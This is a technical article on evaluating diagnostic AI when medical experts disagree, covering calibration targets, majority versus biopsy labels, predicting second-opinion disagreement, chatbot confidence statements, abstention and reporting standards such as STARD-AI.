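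They tested this on 500 chest X-rays from the CheXpert collection. Five radiologists supplied the majority label, and three others, who had no part in the answer key, read the same films. The table gives the share of X-rays on which each matched the majority. (Support devices are objects such as pacemakers and tubes, and newer models have since superseded both of those tested.)

| Finding | Votes | X-rays | Outside radiologists | Gemini 3 | GPT-5.1 |
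|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support devices | 3 to 2 | 50 | 67% | 62% | 60% |
| | 4 to 1 | 105 | 90% | 77% | 76% |
| | 5 to 0 | 345 | 98% | 72% | 72% |
| Enlarged heart | 3 to 2 | 142 | 66% | 63% | 56% |
| | 4 to 1 | 196 | 79% | 72% | 71% |
| | 5 to 0 | 162 | 98% | 91% | 90% |

The models were only 5 to 7 points behind the radiologists at recognizing support devices on the films that split the panel, but 26 points behind on the unanimous films. The ranking of models can also reverse. Gemini 2.5 seemed better than Gemini 3 on the most contested films, but Gemini 3 was better on the unanimous ones.

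One of the paper's more striking results, on enlarged hearts, is less solid. Gemini 3 and the radiologists had almost the same F1 score overall (0.66 and 0.68), but on the unanimous films they scored 0.35 and 0.70. F1 combines the share of positives a reader finds with the share of her positive calls that are right. Only about six of the 162 unanimous films showed an enlarged heart, so a few mistakes could account for the gap. F1 also falls when a finding is rare. By Elangovan and colleagues' formula, an expert who matches the majority 90% of the time has an expected F1 of 0.90 if half the films are positive and 0.15 if 1% are.

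They also analysed about 200,000 mammograms, but had no outside reader for these, so they simulated one by picking at random from the labels used to make the answer key. Such a reader always scores 100% on unanimous cases, so the result can't show how well a real radiologist would do. The skin-photograph benchmark avoids this problem by comparing each dermatologist with the other two.

Contested cases can separate experts from guessers if the test uses vote shares. Where experts split 60 to 40, a forecast of 60% has a better expected Brier score against a random expert's vote than a forecast of 50% (0.24 versus 0.25), though detecting that difference reliably takes about 400 readings. Elangovan and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that contested cases can't separate the two even with vote shares instead of a majority label.

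Sorting cases by how much the experts agreed can make a perfectly calibrated model look miscalibrated. Suppose that 70% of all experts would diagnose melanoma for each lesion in a set, and a model gives each lesion a 70% probability of melanoma. If five experts read each lesion, all five will say melanoma about 17% of the time by chance. The vote share on those lesions is 100%, so the model appears underconfident by 30 percentage points, even though its probability matches the share of all experts who would diagnose melanoma.

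Developers can avoid this problem by sorting the cases with some readers' votes and scoring the model with others'. The earlier network gave each of 200 lesions an 80% chance of melanoma and had an ECE of zero, even though all experts diagnosed melanoma in 100 of the lesions and only 60% did in each of the rest. With five readers per lesion, a developer can sort the lesions using three readers' votes and test the network against the other two readers' votes.

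| First three readers | Lesions | Network's probability | "Melanoma" votes from the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 128 | 80% | 91% |
| Split | 72 | 80% | 60% |

The network's predictions are 11 points too low for one group and 20 points too high for the other, which the overall ECE could not show. A model that predicted the expert distribution for every lesion would be calibrated in both groups.

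### A procedure for small panels

1. **Define the pool.** Decide whose opinions the model should predict, such as dermatologists at hospitals that would use it, and recruit readers from that group.
2. **Assign readers at random.** Each case should get its own random draw from the pool, and readers should answer before they see anyone else's opinion or the model's.
3. **Choose the number of readers by what the test must show.** One per case is enough for ECE or a Brier score. Estimating the error on individual cases, or testing predictions of disagreement, takes at least two. If money is short, give every case one reading and a random subset of cases five.
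4. **Keep some readings apart.** On the cases with five, use three to sort by agreement and two to score the model. Any doctor whose performance the study compares with the model's should have no part in the answer key.
5. **Score against individual votes.** Use the Brier score or log loss, and apply the small-panel correction to squared errors. To get a margin of error, resample whole patients together with all their readings, since two readings of one lesion are not two patients.
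6. **Publish every reading.** Include an anonymous code for each reader and keep ranked lists in their original order, so that nobody has to reconstruct who said what. For each level of agreement, give the number of cases, the number of readers and the share of cases with the disease, as Elangovan and colleagues recommend.

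## Which target suits which decision?

A developer who has kept every reading and has biopsy results for some cases can calibrate a model to any of the targets described so far. The best choice depends on how people will use the model's output.

### Deciding whether to treat

A doctor deciding on treatment needs the probability of disease. The reasoning behind the earlier 10% threshold for a biopsy works for any balance of harms. If missing a melanoma is $r$ times as bad as doing an unneeded biopsy, and $p$ is the probability of melanoma, the biopsy is better when $pr > 1-p$, or

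$$p > \frac{1}{1+r}.$$

If missing a melanoma is 19 times as bad, the threshold is 5%.

Now suppose five dermatologists all call a lesion a harmless mole, but 8% of similar lesions turn out to be melanomas. Skipping the biopsy has an expected harm of 0.08 × 19 = 1.52, compared with 0.92 for doing it, so the patient should have one. The votes don't reflect this risk, so a doctor who relied on a model calibrated to vote shares would skip the biopsy.

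The threshold can differ between patients. If a biopsy is more dangerous than usual for a frail patient, $r$ might be only 9. His threshold is then 10%, so the same 8% risk no longer justifies a biopsy. If the model outputs a probability, the doctor and patient can decide whether the risk justifies a biopsy.

*TRIAGE* (Fazilati, Rajabi and colleagues, 2026), a review of how to evaluate diagnostic AI, recommends reporting calibration together with decision-curve analysis, which weighs the benefits and harms of acting at different thresholds. Suppose a clinic has 200 lesions like the one above, 16 of them melanomas. Biopsying them all finds the 16 melanomas but causes 184 unneeded biopsies. Since 19 unneeded biopsies count as much harm as one missed melanoma, the 184 do as much harm as missing 184/19 = 9.7 melanomas. The net benefit is therefore equivalent to finding 16 − 9.7 = 6.3 melanomas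 with no unneeded biopsies.

But if the answer key is the panel's majority vote, none of the 200 lesions counts as a melanoma. The same analysis then gives 200 unneeded biopsies and a net loss of 10.5, and following that result would mean skipping biopsies that help patients.

### Deciding whether to ask for a second opinion

A doctor deciding whether to ask a colleague needs to know how likely the colleague is to disagree. This depends on whether anyone has already read the case and, if so, what they said. When dermatologists split 70 to 30 between melanoma and a mole, the chance that two of them will disagree is 42% before either has read the case. Once the first has read it, the chance that the second will disagree is 70% if the first said "mole" and 30% if she said "melanoma".

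*Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2018) compares two ways of predicting doctors' disagreement about diabetic retinopathy from retinal photographs. The indirect method trains a network to predict the distribution of doctors' grades, then uses it to calculate how often two doctors will differ. The direct method trains a network on the disagreement itself.

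The direct method has an advantage when doctors know things the photograph doesn't show, such as the patient's history. Suppose two equally large groups of patients have photographs that the network can't tell apart. In one group, 90% of doctors would refer the patient to a specialist, and in the other, 30% would. The indirect network predicts 60% for everyone, which implies that two doctors will disagree 48% of the time. The true disagreement rates are 18% and 42%, or 30% on average, and a network trained directly on disagreement can learn that average. Raghu and colleagues prove that the indirect method overestimates disagreement whenever the image leaves out relevant information that doctors have.

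In practice the direct method predicted disagreement only slightly better than the best indirect network, with an AUC of 0.781 compared with 0.766. An ordinary indirect network reached 0.734. Raghu and colleagues also ranked images by how far individual doctors' grades strayed from a consensus that specialists had reached through discussion. The direct networks' rankings were about as accurate as a ranking based on five doctors' grades, and the indirect networks' rankings were about as accurate as one based on four.

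AUC and rankings are enough for a clinic that can give second readings to 10% of its patients and wants to pick the most disputed cases. They don't show whether experts disagree on about 30% of the cases where the model predicts a 30% chance of disagreement.

*CheXthought* (Sharma, Long and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to 50,312 chest X-rays, each read by between 2 and 36 radiologists or trainees. Its model predicted an average disagreement rate of 36.0% on 300 test X-rays, and the actual rate was 31.8%. The model's predictions for individual findings were poor. It predicted the most disagreement (39.2%) about whether an X-ray was normal, which was the question radiologists disagreed about least (26.4%). Predicting 32% for every finding would have been more accurate for seven of the nine.

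More promisingly, the study predicts how often an AI model will disagree with radiologists separately from how often radiologists will disagree with one another. If radiologists are likely to disagree with one another, the case may need a more senior reader. If they are likely to agree with one another but not with the AI, the doctor should be wary of the AI's answer. Agreement among several AI models can't replace this check. When judging whether an X-ray was normal, three AI models disagreed with one another 24.4% of the time but with radiologists 44.1% of the time.

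A second opinion is most useful when it could change the patient's care, so a hospital might do better to predict disagreement about referral or surgery than about the exact diagnosis. A second opinion is also unlikely to catch mistakes that experts share. If five dermatologists wrongly call a lesion a mole, a sixth would probably agree with them, and the patient would still need a biopsy.

### Predicting a panel's decision

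A doctor preparing a case may want to predict what a tumour board (a group of specialists who meet to plan cancer treatment) will recommend, or whether an insurer's medical panel will approve a drug. In both cases the doctor is predicting the group's decision, so a majority target makes sense if the group decides by majority.

To predict a panel's decision, the best training data are that panel's past decisions. Votes from experts who read the cases separately are a weaker substitute, because panel members hear one another's arguments. *AI Consilium* (2026), which tests language models as a source of second opinions, cites reviews of cancer care in which team discussions often changed the treatment plan. The effect depended on who was on the team and how complete their information was. *AI Consilium* also warns that consensus doesn't guarantee a correct decision. A 90% chance that an insurer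 will refuse to cover a drug isn't evidence that the drug wouldn't help.

The forecast can also influence the decision. If board members see an 85% forecast for surgery before they meet, some may defer to it, and the model will look better calibrated than it otherwise would. A fair test would use meetings whose members hadn't seen the forecast.

### Diagnoses that depend on a convention

If experts disagree about where a category begins, the developer should say whose definition the model follows. A "70% chance of DCIS" is ambiguous for a slide on the border between atypia and DCIS. The developer can test a more specific prediction, such as a 70% chance that a named panel, using a named edition of a guideline, would classify the slide as DCIS.

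When a guideline turns a measurement into a category, it is often better to predict the measurement. Suppose a model estimates that 46% of a lung tumour's cells carry PD-L1, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 8 points. The chance that the true figure is above the 50% cutoff is about 31%. If a new guideline lowered the cutoff to 40%, the chance would become 77%, and the model would not need retraining.

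### One patient, five probabilities

The lesion with an 8% risk of melanoma shows how much the targets can differ. If 4% of all dermatologists would call it melanoma, about 82% of five-member panels would unanimously call it a mole. In the other 18%, someone would suspect melanoma. If she persuades her colleagues in one of every nine such panels, about 2% of all panels would call it melanoma. The example also assumes that 20% of the clinic's lesions are melanomas, and that dermatologists generally recognize 60% of melanomas and 95% of moles.

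| Target | Probability of melanoma | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Expert distribution | 4% | Would another dermatologist call it melanoma? |
| Majority label, panel of five | Under 0.1% | Would most of the panel vote for melanoma? |
| Adjudicated label, panel of five | 2% | Would the panel settle on melanoma after discussion? |
| Truth inferred from five "mole" votes | 0.3% | Is it melanoma, if the readers' errors are independent? |
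| Biopsy result | 8% | Is it melanoma? |

Only the last figure exceeds the 5% biopsy threshold. The inferred probability is also meant to be a disease risk, but it is far too low because these dermatologists all tend to miss the same harmless-looking melanomas.

### Showing doctors two numbers

Software could show the doctor both the disease risk and the expected disagreement. For this patient, it might estimate that 8 in 100 similar lesions are melanomas and that 4 in 100 dermatologists would call this one melanoma. She could conclude that a biopsy is worthwhile but a second opinion on the photograph probably isn't. For a rash with a 1% risk of anything serious and a 45% chance of disagreement about which benign condition it is, she might skip the biopsy but ask a colleague which cream to use.

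Studies of simpler displays give reasons for caution. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Proximal Early Caries Lesion Detection*, 21 dental professionals and students looked for early tooth decay on X-rays. With AI support, their judgements moved closer to the AI's and they became more confident, even when they were wrong. The support didn't significantly change the accuracy of the more experienced groups. Wang and colleagues cite a randomized trial in which wrong suggestions from a language model lowered physicians' diagnostic accuracy by 14 percentage points, although the physicians had training in AI and could ignore the model.

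Clinicians don't always follow the software, though. *Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence* compared radiographers' consensus on 30 examinations with an AI's yes-or-no answers. The consensus and the AI differed on four, all with below-average image quality. A warning about expected disagreement might therefore be most useful when the image looks clear and the doctor has no obvious reason for doubt. None of these studies tested such a warning, so the case for showing two numbers is based on reasoning rather than trials.

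### What a chatbot's confidence refers to

A probability is harder to interpret when a language model answers a health question in its own words. Suppose a man asks a chatbot about his chest pain, and it replies that he should go to hospital and that it is 80% sure. The 80% could be the chance that he is having a heart attack, which hospital tests could check. It could also be the chance that a physician would give him the same advice, or that a physician would rate the reply as good. The last two depend on which physicians one asks, and HealthBench shows how often physicians disagree about what a good reply is.

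*AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models reflect physicians' disagreement about how urgently patients need care. Five emergency physicians rated each case on a four-level scale, from staying at home to going to the emergency department immediately. Their ratings were far apart for 217 cases. Twelve models, since superseded by newer ones, each chose a level five times for each of these cases.

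The models' answers were generally more concentrated than the physicians'. Making a model's distribution of answers match the physicians' would require moving its probability by an average of 0.8 to almost 1 level. Chance explains part of this gap. If physicians in general split evenly between two neighbouring levels, five answers from a perfect model would still differ from five physicians' ratings by about 0.25 levels on average. The researchers also selected these cases because the five ratings were far apart, so a new panel would probably be less divided.

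The same study shows that a confidence figure for one kind of answer may not apply to another. On cases with a clear answer, Claude Opus 4.7 underestimated the urgency 7% of the time when it had to choose an urgency level, and 26% of the time when it replied in ordinary conversation. A developer who calibrated the model's multiple-choice answers would know little about the advice that patients read. A reply's advice can also be unclear. When two of the researchers independently judged the urgency conveyed by 132 replies, they agreed on only 73%.

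A chatbot should therefore state its confidence in a specific claim that someone can check. "There is an 80% chance that an emergency physician would tell you to come in tonight" is much clearer than "I am 80% sure."

### Does it help to abstain on contested cases?

A model can also abstain and refer the patient to a clinician. Suppose a referral does the same harm whether or not the model would have been right, a wrong answer does ten times that harm, and a correct answer does none. The model should then abstain when its chance of being wrong is above 10%. Expert disagreement is only a rough guide to that chance, since experts can agree on a wrong diagnosis.

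*CROWD-CALIBRATOR* (Khurana et al., 2024) tested abstention based on human disagreement in two language tasks, detecting hate speech and judging whether one sentence implies another. A second model predicts how people's votes will split, and the main model abstains if its probabilities are too far from that split. This matched or beat the usual methods of deciding when to abstain. However, a model that gives 50% to each answer is close to an evenly divided crowd, so it answers despite being uncertain. Khurana and colleagues therefore also tried a version that penalizes uncertain predictions.

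Abstaining on contested cases can make a model look better than it is. Suppose physicians agree with the majority 95% of the time on half of a test's questions and 60% of the time on the other half. A physician who answers everything will match the majority on 77.5% of the questions. If she skips the contested half, her score rises to 95%, but her diagnostic skill is the same and half of the patients get no answer.

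Models may also abstain for the wrong reasons. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) gave language models medical exam questions, sometimes with an option to abstain and sometimes with an essential detail removed. They measured uncertainty by the number of answers in a model's conformal prediction set. Adding the option generally increased uncertainty much more than removing the detail did, whereas a good doctor would react more to the missing detail. Part of the increase may occur simply because the abstain option is one more answer the set can include.

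A model that abstains to avoid mistakes can also withhold many correct answers. Wang and colleagues' method for catching unanimous mistakes checks whether a model's eight identical answers rest on compatible reasons, and whether the model keeps its answer after reading evidence against it. In one test, the method answered 55% of the questions on which the model had been unanimous, and the error rate fell from 13.4% to 9.0%. At those rates, applying it to all 746 unanimous answers would withhold about 63 wrong answers and 270 right ones. That could be worthwhile if a clinician is available to take over, but much less so for a patient who has nobody else to ask.

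When physicians disagree about a case, a model may be able to help by explaining the dispute. Linzmayer and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 physicians' conflicting ratings and asked it to identify what they disagreed about and choose a level of urgency. An expert reviewed 20 of the most disputed cases and rated the explanations 4.75 out of 5 on average, but agreed with the model's choice of urgency in only 10. If physicians disagree because a fact is missing, such as how long a patient has been in pain, the model can ask for it.

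### What reporting standards require

The main reporting standard for studies of diagnostic AI is STARD-AI, which Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues published in September 2025 in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*. Under *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, researchers should state what the test is for and how it fits into the clinical workflow. Readers need this information to judge whether a study used a suitable target.

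Under STARD-AI and similar guidelines, researchers should also describe the reference standard, why they chose it, how many people labelled the cases, what qualifications those people had, and how much their labels varied. But according to *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of AI for finding inflammation around the tips of tooth roots, none of the guidelines covers whether the labels came from evidence independent of the test. A study can therefore meet every requirement even if its labels came from dentists who looked at the same X-rays as the AI.

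The review mentions a label that detects only 27% of the disease that tissue examination confirms. Suppose half of a group of teeth are diseased, and such a label never marks a healthy tooth as diseased. It will mark 13.5% of the teeth as diseased, and a model calibrated to it will predict an average risk of 13.5% for the group instead of 50%. Fully reporting where the labels came from wouldn't correct these probabilities.

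Researchers who review diagnostic studies use a set of tools called QUADAS to judge the risk of bias. According to *Appraising Artificial Intelligence Studies in Dental and Maxillofacial Imaging*, the current version is QUADAS-3, which assesses individual results instead of giving each study a single verdict. If a study tests a model against both a panel's opinion and biopsy results, reviewers interested in both comparisons should assess each one separately.
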